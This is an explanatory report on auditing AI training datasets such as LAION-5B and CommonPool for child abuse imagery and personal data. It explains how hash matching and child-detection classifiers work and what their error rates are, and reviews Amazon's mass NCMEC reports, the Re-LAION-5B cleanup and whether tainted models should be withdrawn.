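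The audit's best-supported estimate concerns résumés. A keyword search of a sample containing a thousandth of CommonPool returned 3,634 pictures that the team could download, and 805 of them were legible and did not look fake. The researchers looked for each person online and matched 168, requiring at least three details to agree, such as job title, city and graduation year. Scaling up from the sample suggests about 168,000 such résumés in the full dataset, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. The published figure of "at least 136,000" is the bottom of that range and leaves out résumés of people the team could not find online. Scaling up all 805 the same way would give about 800,000.

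Many of the 168 résumés included a home or postal address, and some disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children. Most were probably copies of files posted elsewhere, since 107 of the 168 were on image servers belonging to Bing and Pinterest. If an applicant deletes the original, the copy that CommonPool links to may remain online.

CommonPool's makers tried to protect people by running a face detector over the pictures. The download program blurs the detected faces unless the user switches this off. Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector missed faces in at least 100 million pictures. Of 139 pictures that showed faces and had text giving a full name together with religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, 20 had no marking that would have triggered the blur. The dataset's table also records the exact position of each detected face, which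 makes the faces easier to extract.

When a picture is deleted or blocked by its website, its caption stays in CommonPool, along with any names it contains. In April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the sample no longer produced a picture, and in about a fifth of those cases the website refused permission. Text of this kind can be a risk on its own. Hong and colleagues cite research in which attackers extracted personal information that ChatGPT had memorized from its training data.

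Audits of CommonPool have looked mostly at English. Lee and colleagues, who studied whether owners had objected to the use of their pictures, kept only entries with English captions, and Hong and colleagues focused on English when they annotated text. India and the United States were the two most common countries in the résumés that Hong and colleagues matched, so an audit in Hindi or Tamil might find much that theirs missed.

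## How does hash matching work, and how often is it wrong?

Most of the abuse images described so far were found by software that matched their hashes to a list of known material. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with companies. Its analysts look at an image at least three times before they add it to the list. Matching software can still miss a copy of a listed image or flag a picture that has nothing to do with abuse.

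### Cryptographic hashes

A cryptographic hash function, such as MD5 or SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. The MD5 hash of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with 9e107d9d. Adding a full stop to the end of the sentence produces a completely different hash, which begins with e4d909c2.

Accidental matches practically never happen. MD5 has 2¹²⁸ possible codes, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Comparing LAION-5B's 5.85 billion entries with the charities' 16.2 million hashes takes about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ comparisons, so with codes of this length the chance of even one accidental match is below one in 10²¹. If an image flagged this way turns out to be harmless, its hash was almost certainly included in the list by mistake.

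The weakness, which also limited LAION's search, is that resized and re-saved copies do not match.

### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash is a code that describes how a picture looks, so a re-saved copy gets the same or a similar hash. *MONET* (2026), a paper presenting a training set for image generators, describes a common version called pHash. The software converts the picture to shades of grey and shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which expresses the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine. It keeps the 64 broadest patterns and writes a 1 for each that is stronger than the median and a 0 for the rest. Shrinking or re-saving a picture mostly affects the fine patterns, which the hash leaves out.

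Facebook's PDQ is related to pHash but produces a longer hash, of 256 bits. According to *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), it also gives each picture a quality score, so users can set aside pictures too uniform for a useful hash.

Microsoft has never published the full algorithm of PhotoDNA, which Stanford used in its audit. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (Steinebach, 2024) reconstructs it from public descriptions. The software shrinks the picture to 26 by 26 grey pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping squares. For each square, it computes four numbers that measure how sharply brightness rises and falls horizontally and vertically. The hash consists of these 144 numbers, each between 0 and 255.

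To compare two hashes, the software computes a distance. For codes made of bits, this is usually the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which the codes differ. For PhotoDNA it is usually the Euclidean distance between the lists *a* and *b*:

d(*a*, *b*) = √((*a*₁ − *b*₁)² + (*a*₂ − *b*₂)² + … + (*a*₁₄₄ − *b*₁₄₄)²)

The software flags a picture if its distance from any hash on the list is no greater than a threshold, which the operator chooses.

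A toy hash with eight bits shows what the threshold does. Suppose the software shrinks a listed picture to eight patches with brightness 200, 180, 90, 40, 210, 125, 115 and 30. The median is 120, so the code is 11001100. A website then re-saves the picture, and the sixth and seventh patches change slightly, to 119 and 121. The median is still 120, but these two patches have crossed it, and the code becomes 11001010. The Hamming distance is 2. The table adds three more pictures:

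| Picture | Code | Distance from listed picture | Threshold 2 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-saved copy | 11001010 | 2 | Flagged | Flagged |
| More heavily altered copy | 10101010 | 4 | Missed | Flagged |
| Unrelated picture A | 11000011 | 4 | Not flagged | False alarm |
| Unrelated picture B | 00111010 | 6 | Not flagged | Not flagged |

No threshold gets all four right, because the altered copy and picture A are equally far from the listed picture. Eight bits are too few. Half of them are always 1s, so only 70 codes are possible, and 53 of those are within a distance of 4 from the listed one. Longer codes allow much larger distances between pictures, but they do not remove the problem.

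### Misses against false alarms

To measure how often PhotoDNA misses copies, Steinebach took 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses and re-saved them with ordinary compression. At a threshold of 0, PhotoDNA matched none of the copies to their originals. It matched about 5% at a threshold of 25, 48% at 50, 76% at 75 and 91% at 100. Steinebach knows of no official threshold, so two companies using PhotoDNA with the same hash list may find quite different numbers of images.

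False alarms can occur even when two codes are almost identical. *MONET* shows groups of unrelated pictures whose 64-bit codes differ by a single bit. Some are patterns of horizontal stripes, and others show a small object on a plain background, such as a bird, a coffee mug, or a product on white. Pictures like these look alike once the software has discarded the detail, and a web-scale dataset contains enormous numbers of product photographs.

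A short hash code can't always keep false matches as rare as an operator wants. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) tested several hashes on altered copies of pictures. To allow only one false match per 100 million pairs, a 64-bit pHash would have needed a threshold below zero, so even identical codes were not strong enough evidence of a match. The 256-bit PDQ still worked at one false match per 10 million pairs, but it found only about half of the altered copies.

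Reviewing only the flagged images can make a search look nearly perfect while hiding how many copies it missed. In *Dataset Collections* (2026), a study of duplicates in collections of medical scans, people compared 5,000 pairs of images by eye. Of the flagged pairs, which fell below the chosen threshold, 99% were true duplicates. About a quarter of the pairs above the threshold were also duplicates, most of which were not far above it. Each pair consisted of an image and its nearest candidate, so duplicates would be far rarer among random pairs.

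People can also deliberately defeat perceptual hashes, and error rates measured on ordinary copies do not account for this. Neither type of hash can find material that is not already on a hash list, a limit that *CaseLinker* (2026) calls fundamental.

### One in 50 billion?

Published error rates for PhotoDNA are very low, but their basis is unclear. In 2023 the European Commission put its false positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, trace this number to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft, and note that the report does not explain how he arrived at it. Steinebach cites another claim, attributed to NCMEC, of less than one false positive in a trillion and less than 2% of copies missed. He suspects that this claim mixes test results with mathematical assumptions.

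It can easily be too optimistic to assume that every value in a PhotoDNA hash is equally likely. If that were true, the average value would be 127.5. Across 160,000 photographs, Steinebach found an average of about 64, with low values much more common than high ones. Real hashes are therefore concentrated in part of the range of possible hashes, which makes chance matches more likely.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel looked for false matches among unmodified pictures. With PhotoDNA, they found different pictures with very similar hashes after computing between about 25,000 and 131,000 hashes, depending on the threshold. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pictures, so 25,000 pictures form about 0.3 billion pairs and 131,000 form 8.6 billion. If the rate of 1 in 50 billion refers to pairs, one false match in this many pairs is several times that rate, and perhaps more than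 a hundred times. This comparison is rough because it uses only the first match found at each threshold.

The gap between theory and practice was wider for NeuralHash, which Apple built to detect known abuse images in people's photo libraries. In theory, two of its 96-bit codes should first match by chance after around 280 trillion pictures. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found several chance matches among about 65,000 photographs of faces. Apple, which had withdrawn its scanning plan after criticism in 2021, reproduced the results. These results matter for training data because so many web pictures show faces.

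### Why rare material produces mostly false alarms

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about nearly everything it flags if the material is rare enough. Precision, the share of flagged items that really are what the detector was looking for, depends on the prevalence *p* (the share of scanned items that are abuse material), the hit rate *h* (the share of that material the detector flags) and the false-alarm rate *f* (the share of all other items it flags by mistake):

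precision = *p* · *h* / (*p* · *h* + (1 − *p*) · *f*)

The numerator is the share of all scanned items that the detector flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share it flags by mistake. When *p* is one in a million, *f* also has to be around one in a million for even half of the flags to be correct.

Amazon's scan of public web data in 2025 is the best-documented example. Amazon flagged 1,098,047 items as possible CSAM, removed them before training its models and reported them to NCMEC. Its reviewers later confirmed 4,376 and classed the other 99.60% as false positives. The precision was therefore

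4,376 / 1,098,047 ≈ 0.4%,

or about one correct flag in 250.

Calculating the false-alarm rate also requires the number of items scanned, and Amazon says only that there were "billions". If there were 5 billion, then

*f* ≈ 1,093,671 / 5,000,000,000 ≈ 0.022%
*p* · *h* = 4,376 / 5,000,000,000 ≈ 0.9 per million.

On that assumption, the software wrongly flagged 0.02% of the harmless items, and confirmed material made up just under one item in a million. With 2 billion items, the false-alarm rate would be 0.055% and the confirmed share 2.2 per million. With 10 billion, they would be 0.011% and 0.4 per million. In every case, 0.4% of the flagged items were confirmed. The true prevalence is higher than the confirmed share if the software missed anything, and Amazon has not published an estimate of how much it missed.

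The same software would be far more precise on a dataset such as NudeNet, where C3P's finds made up about one picture in a thousand. A detector that found all of these with a false-alarm rate of 0.022% would have a precision of about 82%. Its precision might be lower in practice, because NudeNet's many other nude pictures may resemble listed images more closely than ordinary web pictures do. Precision measured on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to precision on another.

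An Amazon spokesperson, quoted in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, attributed the company's false alarms to its deliberate use of an "over-inclusive threshold" when comparing the data with a database of known abuse images. That is plausible, but scale alone might have produced a similar result. If PhotoDNA's false-match rate of 1 in 50 billion is correct and applies to each pair of images compared, then checking one picture against NCMEC's list takes 12.1 million comparisons, and about one harmless picture in 4,100 would match something. Among 5 billion pictures, that makes 1.2 million false alarms, close to what Amazon reported.

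The closeness may be a coincidence. Amazon has not named its hash function, list or threshold, and has said only that it did not use Thorn's technology. Still, the calculation shows that an error rate means little until its publisher explains whether it applies to each comparison or to each picture scanned. If the rate applied to each picture, a scan of 5 billion pictures would most likely produce no false alarms.

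### A million reports that nobody could use

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) recommends that people review potential matches, because different pictures can have matching hashes. For Amazon's photo storage service, reviewers checked the matches before the company reported 21,437 images. For the training data, Amazon filed the reports first and reviewed the items later.

The reports also contained almost nothing to act on. NCMEC told Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn that they included neither the file nor its hash value, according to an update in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. US law does not specify what a report must contain.

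The reports did have the "Generative AI" box ticked. In July 2025, The New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The headline said AI-generated abuse images were "flooding the Internet". About 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon. According to Techdirt, the newspaper added a correction a day later saying the total also included attempts to create material. The correction still did not mention old photographs in training data.

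NCMEC could have cleared up this confusion but added to it. In September 2025, its *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* announced that reports of generative AI related to child sexual exploitation had risen from 6,835 in the first half of 2024 to 440,419 in the first half of 2025. The post described offenders using AI to create explicit images but did not mention Amazon's scan, which accounted for most of the increase. A press release for a Senate bill also cited the supposed surge.

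The misunderstanding lasted until 29 January 2026, when Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) revealed where the reports came from. Amazon said none of them concerned AI-generated material. Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC the same day. She pointed out that at least 78% of the "Generative AI" reports in that half-year involved no generated images, and asked NCMEC to replace the single checkbox with more specific options. NCMEC answered that it was at an early stage of modernising its system, but that a better form would not help if companies left out the details.

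The correction was itself overstated at first. Pfefferkorn's letter described all 380,000 reports as matches to known CSAM, and Techdirt wrote that Amazon had been reporting images of real victims. The next day, Pfefferkorn noted in an update that many were probably false matches. If the precision for the whole year also held for the first half, only about 1,500 of the reports concerned abuse images.

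Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, was still using the old reading a month later. In a March letter to NCMEC (Grassley, 2026), he used the figure of 440,419 to illustrate how fast AI-related cases were growing. He also cited Bloomberg's story about Amazon's training data.

NCMEC's reply to Grassley led to an inquiry into eight companies in April. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), law enforcement could not act on any of Amazon's 1.1 million reports. An Amazon representative had told NCMEC that the company's systems were "intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content.

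Amazon (2026) told Grassley in a letter of 22 April that it had reviewed the items and withdrawn 1,093,671 reports, but the published statistics remain inconsistent. NCMEC still includes Amazon's 1.1 million reports in its total of 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025, while EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) gives the lower number in its headline. The article does not explain the difference, which is probably Amazon's share.

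### Was Amazon right to scan so broadly?

A loose threshold makes good sense for cleaning a training set. If Amazon scanned 5 billion items, false alarms removed about one in 4,600, a negligible loss for a model, whereas a missed abuse image would have gone into training. In a statement to Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, Amazon said it had warned NCMEC in 2024, when it set up the reporting channel, that third-party data would not give it enough information for actionable reports. It said it had kept the channel separate so that these reports would not dilute its others.

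NCMEC objects to the lack of detail in the reports, not to the scanning. Fallon McNulty, who runs its CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that her staff could not trace an image or get it removed without knowing its source. "There's nothing then that can be done with those reports," she said, according to The Star. Other companies had sent far fewer reports from their AI work, but with details that NCMEC could pass on to the police. NCMEC also told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only a week before her letter. Amazon helps fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board, so the two organisations had plenty of opportunity to talk.

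The Washington Times (2026) reports that false positives make investigators waste time on bogus leads. Amazon's reports are very unlikely to have sent anyone after a suspect, because they named none and gave no location. The more serious harm is that some of the 4,376 real images may have stayed online for months longer than necessary, because NCMEC could not send removal notices until Amazon supplied the links. Once NCMEC sends a notice, an image comes down after 2.6 days on average.

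Amazon's explanation for the missing details is also hard to reconcile with what it did later. In January 2026 it said it did not have the data for an actionable report. By 22 April it had reviewed more than a million items and given NCMEC web addresses for the confirmed ones, where available. Perhaps it recovered the addresses with considerable effort, but it has not explained how. The review itself was clearly possible, and the flagged items averaged about 3,000 a day over the year.

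Deletion and reporting need different standards of evidence. A company can delete every picture above a low level of suspicion and report only those that a reviewer has confirmed. Amazon has since adopted this approach. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026), Amazon staff now check detections from the public web before reporting them, and the reports include the file and its source address. In August 2026, NCMEC confirmed that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting.

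Human reviewers would remove false alarms from the reports even if the software produced as many as before, so better reports do not show that the detector has improved. Amazon says that additional filters in its 2026 pipeline "substantially reduce the false positive rate", but it has published no new error figures. To raise precision to 50% with the same number of correct hits, Amazon would have to cut false alarms by a factor of 250. A stricter threshold could achieve part of that reduction, but it would risk letting altered copies of known abuse images back into the training data.

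## Can classifiers find material that no hash list contains?

Hash matching cannot recognise an abuse image that no authorised body has reviewed. To find new material, software has to estimate what a picture shows. It usually does this with a classifier, a trained model that scores how well a picture or caption fits a category. Developers have used general classifiers for sexual content, keyword filters for captions, detectors of children, and classifiers built for abuse imagery. The best public test results are for detectors of children, which mostly flag ordinary, lawful photographs.

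### A general score for sexual content

The unsafe score in LAION-5B's table comes from a small neural network. The network takes a picture's CLIP embedding and returns a number between 0 (safe) and 1 (explicit or unsafe), according to *NSFW Classifier*, NVIDIA's guide to data-curation software that includes the same detector. Because the network needs only the embedding, a developer who already has embeddings for billions of pictures can score them with little computation. But the score does not separate children from adults, so lawful pornography and abuse imagery can both score 0.99.

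LAION's filter for illegal material therefore also needed a check for minors. The 2021 procedure, which LAION still cited in 2024 as its measures against CSAM, removed a picture only if both checks caught it:

share of abuse images removed = share tagged as sexual or doubtful × share of those recognised as showing a minor

Because this rule removes an image only when both checks flag it, the filter can miss more than either check would alone. If each check independently catches 80%, together they remove 64%. In LAION's hand check, the tagger caught a third of the sexual pictures. If it did no better on abuse imagery, the filter would have removed at most a third of that imagery, even with a perfect check for minors.

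The check for minors used captions and embeddings and was far from perfect. Thiel told Hendrix that the keywords included terms that people who post abuse images would not use.

Schuhmann reports that the LAION team inspected pictures the filter had removed, found many harmless ones, and concluded that the procedure was "very conservative". But a filter that removes many harmless pictures can still miss many illegal ones, and this inspection could not detect them because the missed pictures were still in the dataset.

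The unsafe score was much more useful to auditors than the filter had been to LAION. LAION's search of the whole dataset is better evidence of this than Thiel's audit, because the audit concentrated on high-scoring pictures. LAION reports that the overwhelming majority of its matches scored above 0.99 and that the lowest scored 0.95, but the lower figure seems inconsistent with the Stanford finds in LAION's own log that scored below it.

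About 176 million entries, or 3% of the dataset, score above 0.45. An auditor who searches only these will probably still find most of the known material. Abuse imagery is very rare even among these entries, so a developer who wants to remove it without removing all pornography also needs some way of recognising children.

The surviving abuse images received high classifier scores for sexual content, so LAION's filter probably let so much material through mainly because it failed to detect that the images showed minors.

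### How well can software recognise a child?

Researchers can test this ability lawfully with ordinary pictures. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) uses pictures from Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a Google collection of web pictures with cleaned-up captions. Object-detection software found people in 42% of the 2.27 million pictures the researchers could download. Two of the researchers then hand-labelled 10,000 of the pictures that showed people.

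They labelled a picture "child" if it more likely than not showed someone who looked under 18. Drawings, statues and partly visible bodies counted, since the law often covers these too. They labelled 1,675 pictures as showing a child and 8,262 as not, and could not agree on 63. The paper reports a kappa of about 0.98, where 1 means perfect agreement. The 63 unresolved cases alone would produce that value, so it seems to measure agreement after discussion, and their independent judgements must have differed more often.

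Captions were a poor guide to which pictures showed children. Creţu and colleagues used the same 10,000 pictures, which they call CC3M-10k, to test keyword filters. A search for the word "child" and its plural found 10.6% of the pictures with children. A list of 211 words and phrases found 39.5%, and a list of 556 found 46.0% but also flagged 6.7% of the pictures without children. Given only the captions, the large language model DeepSeek-V3 found 45.9% in a test by Kireev and colleagues. Creţu's team raised that to 58.8% by defining "child" precisely and asking the model to explain its answers.

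Many captions don't mention the child. For example, a picture of young athletes may have a caption about trials at a stadium. Captions in CC3M are also cleaner than most web text. In 2,000 hand-labelled pictures from LAION-Face, a part of LAION-400M in which every picture contains a detected face, searching captions for the 211 terms found only 28.3% of the children. Half of LAION's check for minors was a search for words like these.

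Software that estimates age from faces does better, provided it can detect a face. Kireev's team tested Amazon Rekognition, a commercial service that estimates an age range for each face, and counted a picture as showing a child if any range began below 18. This found 64.1% of the pictures of children and wrongly flagged 5.1% of the others. Rekognition detected no face in 15.5% of the pictures of children, often because the face was hidden, very small or drawn, so raising the age limit could find at most 84.5% of them. Reaching that figure meant also flagging 72.1% of the pictures without children.

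Faces and captions complement each other. DeepSeek caught another 11.2% of the children's pictures that Rekognition had missed, which brought the total to 75.3%.

### The best of more than twenty methods

Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 methods on CC3M-10k and the 2,000 LAION-Face pictures. The best single method for images on CC3M-10k was LLaVA, the model that Caetano and colleagues had used on Instagram posts. It found 87.9% of the pictures of children and wrongly flagged 10.9% of the others. Giving LLaVA the caption as well and adding the list of 556 terms raised the detection rate to 93.9%, the highest in the study, but also raised the false-alarm rate to 35.0%.

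This method correctly flagged about 1,573 pictures and wrongly flagged about 2,892, a precision of 35.2%. The word list caused many of the false alarms because the software also matched terms inside longer words, such as "brat" in "celebration". With DeepSeek instead of the list, the hit rate was 91.7% and the false-alarm rate was 17.5%. The list therefore found about 37 more pictures of children than DeepSeek did but raised roughly 1,450 more false alarms, or 39 for each additional picture of a child.

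LLaVA's developers had trained it on part of CC3M, including 1,983 of the test pictures. Leaving those pictures out changed the hit rates by at most about three percentage points.

These results look worse than the 99% that Caetano and colleagues reported for LLaVA, but the tests were very different:

| Study | Test pictures | Detector | Children's pictures found | Others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
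| Kireev and colleagues | CC3M-10k | Rekognition and DeepSeek | 75.3% | 8.2% |
| Creţu and colleagues | CC3M-10k | LLaVA with captions and word list | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| Creţu and colleagues | 2,000 from LAION-Face | Rekognition and DeepSeek | 92.4% | 13.3% |
| Caetano and colleagues | 1,364 selected Instagram pictures | LLaVA | 99.0% | 24.4% |
| Caetano and colleagues | 100,000 from Open Images | LLaVA | 71.7% | 16.2% |

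Caetano's team wanted to protect the privacy of real, identifiable children, so it left out drawings and children whose faces were not visible. Many detectors fail on these cases. The team found its test pictures by searching the accompanying text for words about subjects such as childhood, family and school, then picked 701 pictures of identifiable children by hand. Creţu's team argues that these choices made the task easier and may have inflated the result.

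Caution is also needed because the team tried 24 set-ups with three questions each and reported the highest of the 72 hit rates, measured on the same pictures it had used to choose the best set-up. The chosen set-up missed seven of the 701 pictures of children, and several others missed eight. The chosen set-up did much worse on Open Images, which the team had not used to make the choice, though this was partly because of the wrong labels there.

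LAION-Face is also easier because every picture in it contains a detectable face, so Rekognition alone found 86.1% of the children there, compared with 61.0% on CC3M-10k under the same rule. A developer estimating how a detector will perform on a broad web crawl should give most weight to the CC3M-10k results, though even that collection has unusually good captions.

### What a 6% miss rate leaves behind

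About 7% of all CC3M pictures show children. If the same is true of a dataset of a billion pictures, a filter that misses 6% of them leaves

1,000,000,000 × 0.07 × 0.06 = 4.2 million

pictures of children in the dataset. The method with the 93.9% hit rate found only 87.3% on LAION-Face. With that rate, 8.9 million would remain.

Applied to all of CC3M, the filter discarded 27.2% of the pictures. The children's pictures it caught make up about 6.6% of the collection, so roughly three in four discarded pictures showed no child. At that rate, filtering a billion pictures would remove more than 200 million that show no child. Creţu and colleagues accepted this loss for the image generators they trained on filtered data.

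The time needed to label pictures is a further obstacle, but a company can shorten it by running many processors at once. The team calculates that labelling two billion pictures one at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method. The lower figure is for LLaVA with the word list, which takes 0.17 seconds per picture on one graphics processor. Creţu's team labelled 34.3 million pictures in nine days on eight processors, and at that speed about 470 could label two billion in the same time.

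The figure of 476 years is for Rekognition combined with DeepSeek. Running this in parallel is harder because the services may limit how fast a customer can send requests. It would also cost around $2 million at the prices in the benchmark, which is a lot for a non-profit such as LAION but not for a large AI company.

### Classifiers built for abuse material

Specialised classifiers are designed to recognise abuse imagery directly, whereas a detector of children cannot distinguish an abuse image from a school photograph. Thorn, whose technology Stanford used in its audit, sells Safer Predict, a classifier for finding suspected new material in image and video training sets. The company also offers hash matching for known material.

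Such a classifier faces the same problem of rarity as hash matching. Suppose it recognised 99% of abuse images and wrongly flagged one harmless picture in a thousand. If LAION-5B contained 2,236 abuse images, the classifier would flag about 2,200 of them, along with 5.8 million harmless pictures. Running it only on the 176 million entries with unsafe scores above 0.45 would cut the false alarms to 176,000. If nearly all the abuse images were among those entries, about one flag in 80 would be correct. The real share would probably be lower, because many of the remaining entries would be adult pornography, which is easier to mistake for abuse than other harmless pictures are.

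Stanford avoided much of this problem by sending C3P's analysts only the pictures that the classifier scored highest. Outside parties verified new candidates in Thiel's audit, which is good evidence that such methods can lead analysts to material that hash matching misses.

The Stanford audit does not show how much abuse material the classifier missed. Stanford ran the classifier only on pictures without a PhotoDNA match, so the audit did not test how many known abuse images it would have recognised. Any abuse images with lower scores went undetected. Checking a random sample of low-scoring pictures would hardly help, because LAION-5B had only one hash match per 2.6 million entries. At that rate, analysts could check a million pictures and most likely find nothing.

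A useful test of a classifier needs a large set of confirmed abuse images, which almost nobody may legally hold. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues write in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that these restrictions are why no standardised evaluation datasets exist. They also report that there is no public benchmark for tools that detect harmful requests to image generators and harmful outputs. Some of the researchers work at Thorn, which sells such tools.

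An authorised body could run a classifier on its own collection of confirmed illegal images and publish the hit rate without releasing any of them. It would have to use images that were not in the classifier's training data, or the result would overstate the classifier's performance. It would also need a large set of lawful images, including adult pornography, to measure false alarms. Even then, a high hit rate on older confirmed images would not guarantee the same result on new ones.

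Most published error rates by age and skin tone are for general classifiers of sexual content. Caetano and colleagues cite a study in which these classifiers wrongly flagged harmless pictures more often when they showed women, younger people or people with lighter skin. A developer who filters with such a classifier will therefore discard more harmless pictures of these groups. The study does not measure whether the classifiers also miss more abuse images of some groups than of others.

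The most important measure of an abuse-material classifier is how often it misses images in each age group, and teenagers are probably the hardest group. Caetano's team, whose model often mistook teenagers for adults, noted that people also struggle with such pictures. C3P's analysts had the same difficulty with some of the images Stanford found. If developers train and test classifiers only on images that analysts could confirm, they will leave out many of the most difficult cases and overestimate the hit rate for older teenagers.

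## What happens to a dataset, its copies and its models after a find?

Publishers who correct a dataset normally list what changed. LAION could not publish a list of the links it had removed for suspected CSAM, because the list would have shown people where to find abuse images, some of them still online. Removing the links without a list would also have exposed them, because many people still had the original table and could have compared it with the corrected one to identify the missing rows.

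### Hiding 2,236 links among millions

LAION got round this by removing far more than it needed to. Re-LAION-5B, released on 30 August 2024, leaves out the 2,236 links that matched the hash lists, the links to children's photos that Human Rights Watch had reported, and tens of millions of other entries. Somebody who compares the old and new tables gets all of these together, with nothing to mark the matches. The release comes in two versions, which differ in how LAION used the unsafe score:

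| Version | What LAION removed besides the reported links | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Re-LAION-5B research | Entries that score above 0.95 and have suspicious keywords in their text | 1.121%, or about 65 million |
| Re-LAION-5B research-safe | Entries that score above 0.45, whatever their text | 3.044%, or about 176 million |

The matched links make up about one in 29,000 of the entries missing from the first version and one in 79,000 of those missing from the second.

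These counts look like estimates, since LAION gives the same percentages for the English part and the whole dataset and applies them to round totals. It also puts Re-LAION-5B at 5,526,641,167 pairs, about 320 million fewer than the original, which is more than either filter accounts for. The larger difference makes it harder to identify the links to illegal content by comparing the two versions.

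The filters may also have removed abuse images that were on no hash list. The research version is less likely to have removed them, because it keeps even a picture with a score of 0.99 if the text contains no suspicious keyword. LAION took its keywords from child-protection organisations this time, but keyword searches missed most of the children in Creţu and colleagues' tests on ordinary photographs, so some unlisted abuse images with bland captions probably remain. The research-safe version drops any picture that scores above 0.45, even if its text contains no suspicious keyword, and LAION applies the same rule to its derived datasets.

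LAION announced the release as "thoroughly cleaned of known links to suspected CSAM". The description is true of files identical to those on its partners' lists in July 2024. A developer who downloads the dataset in 2026 should check it again, because the lists have grown since.

Re-LAION-5B contains no new links, and developers can use LAION's hashes from early 2023 to discard files that have changed since. Users must state their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading the tables from Hugging Face. LAION strongly advises against using them for commercial products, though the Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use.

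### Old copies and derived datasets

When the Stanford report appeared, LAION took down the original dataset and all the derived ones it could reach. It urged users to delete or clean their copies, but it cannot force them to. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) points out that everyone who downloaded LAION-5B had links to CSAM. People who had also downloaded the pictures had the files themselves.

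Re-LAION-5B lets these holders clean their copies without looking at any pictures. Their software compares the old table with the new one and deletes every picture whose entry is missing from the new table. The holders lose up to 3% of the pictures and never learn which ones were illegal. LAION recommends this for institutions that have kept the old data in secure storage.

The method also works on a derived dataset that kept LAION's URLs or hashes. If its makers kept only the pictures and wrote new captions, they have to compute hashes first, and any picture they resized will no longer match. LAION's repair does not cover CommonPool, which overlaps with LAION-5B but has a different publisher.

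Gupta urged everyone working on generative AI to search their servers for affected datasets and for models derived from them. Such a search is the only way an organisation can find copies that former staff or students made.

### Should the models go too?

In his 2023 report, Thiel said that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 should no longer be distributed, where feasible, unless their makers had added safety measures. When Re-LAION-5B came out, he praised LAION's improvements and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024).

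Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after the audit. Stanford had called it the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, asked the company Runway why its copy was still public, and a few days later, on 29 August 2024, Runway removed it. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation of research models and code that have not been actively maintained" and did not mention abuse material.

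Runway's decision closed the main official source, but anyone who already had the file could keep it and pass it on. A model of a few gigabytes is much easier to copy than a dataset of several billion pictures. Copies that other people had uploaded were still circulating in 2025, along with the many models that hobbyists had built on the original.

Thorn recommends wider removals. Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* summarises Thorn's advice that hosting sites take down models trained on CSAM as well as models capable of creating it. A ban based on training data would be easy to apply where developers have published their sources, and a victim may reasonably object to any product made with pictures of their abuse. But it would also cover the OpenCLIP models that LAION trained on its datasets, even though those models compare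 pictures with text and cannot generate images. A ban based on ability addresses future harm more directly, but somebody has to test the model, and in the United States a test that produces CSAM is itself a crime.

Kale and colleagues call retraining from scratch the "gold standard" when a developer discovers CSAM in a finished model's training data, but they say it is prohibitively expensive and slow. The cheaper alternative is unlearning, or adjusting the model's weights to remove a concept or the effect of certain examples. Current methods give only probabilistic guarantees, and users can sometimes recover the lost ability with unusual prompts. The researchers want exact unlearning, after which the abuse images would have no effect on the model's output.

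Hosting sites could block known harmful models by listing their hashes, as they do with pictures. But a small change to a model's weights changes its cryptographic hash, so the altered model would no longer match the list.

Gupta suggests preventing the problem with a zero-knowledge proof of training. The developer would give an auditor a mathematical proof that the model was trained on a particular dataset and that the dataset contained no file on a list of known CSAM. The auditor would not need to see the data or the weights. Gupta calls the technique a promising start, but it would not help with new material or with models that already exist.

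### Who should have been told first?

LAION complained that it had heard about the Stanford audit from Bloomberg, one day before publication. It argued that researchers who find a security flaw normally tell the affected organisation first and give it time to act, and that Stanford had known about the problem for "many weeks or even months".

There is a good case for giving early notice of a find. Thiel began his search in September 2023, and anyone could download LAION-5B until 19 December. Each download in those months created another copy that LAION could not recall. Publicizing a find while the dataset is still online also carries a risk, because offenders can learn where to look.

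The comparison with software security is limited. A software company needs time to write a repair, which its users then install. LAION took its dataset offline in less than a day, but it could not repair the copies that others held. Those users had to hear about the problem too, and a public report was the quickest way to reach them. A publisher acting in private might also have deleted only the reported links and put the corrected table online, which would have created the directory that Re-LAION-5B was designed to avoid.

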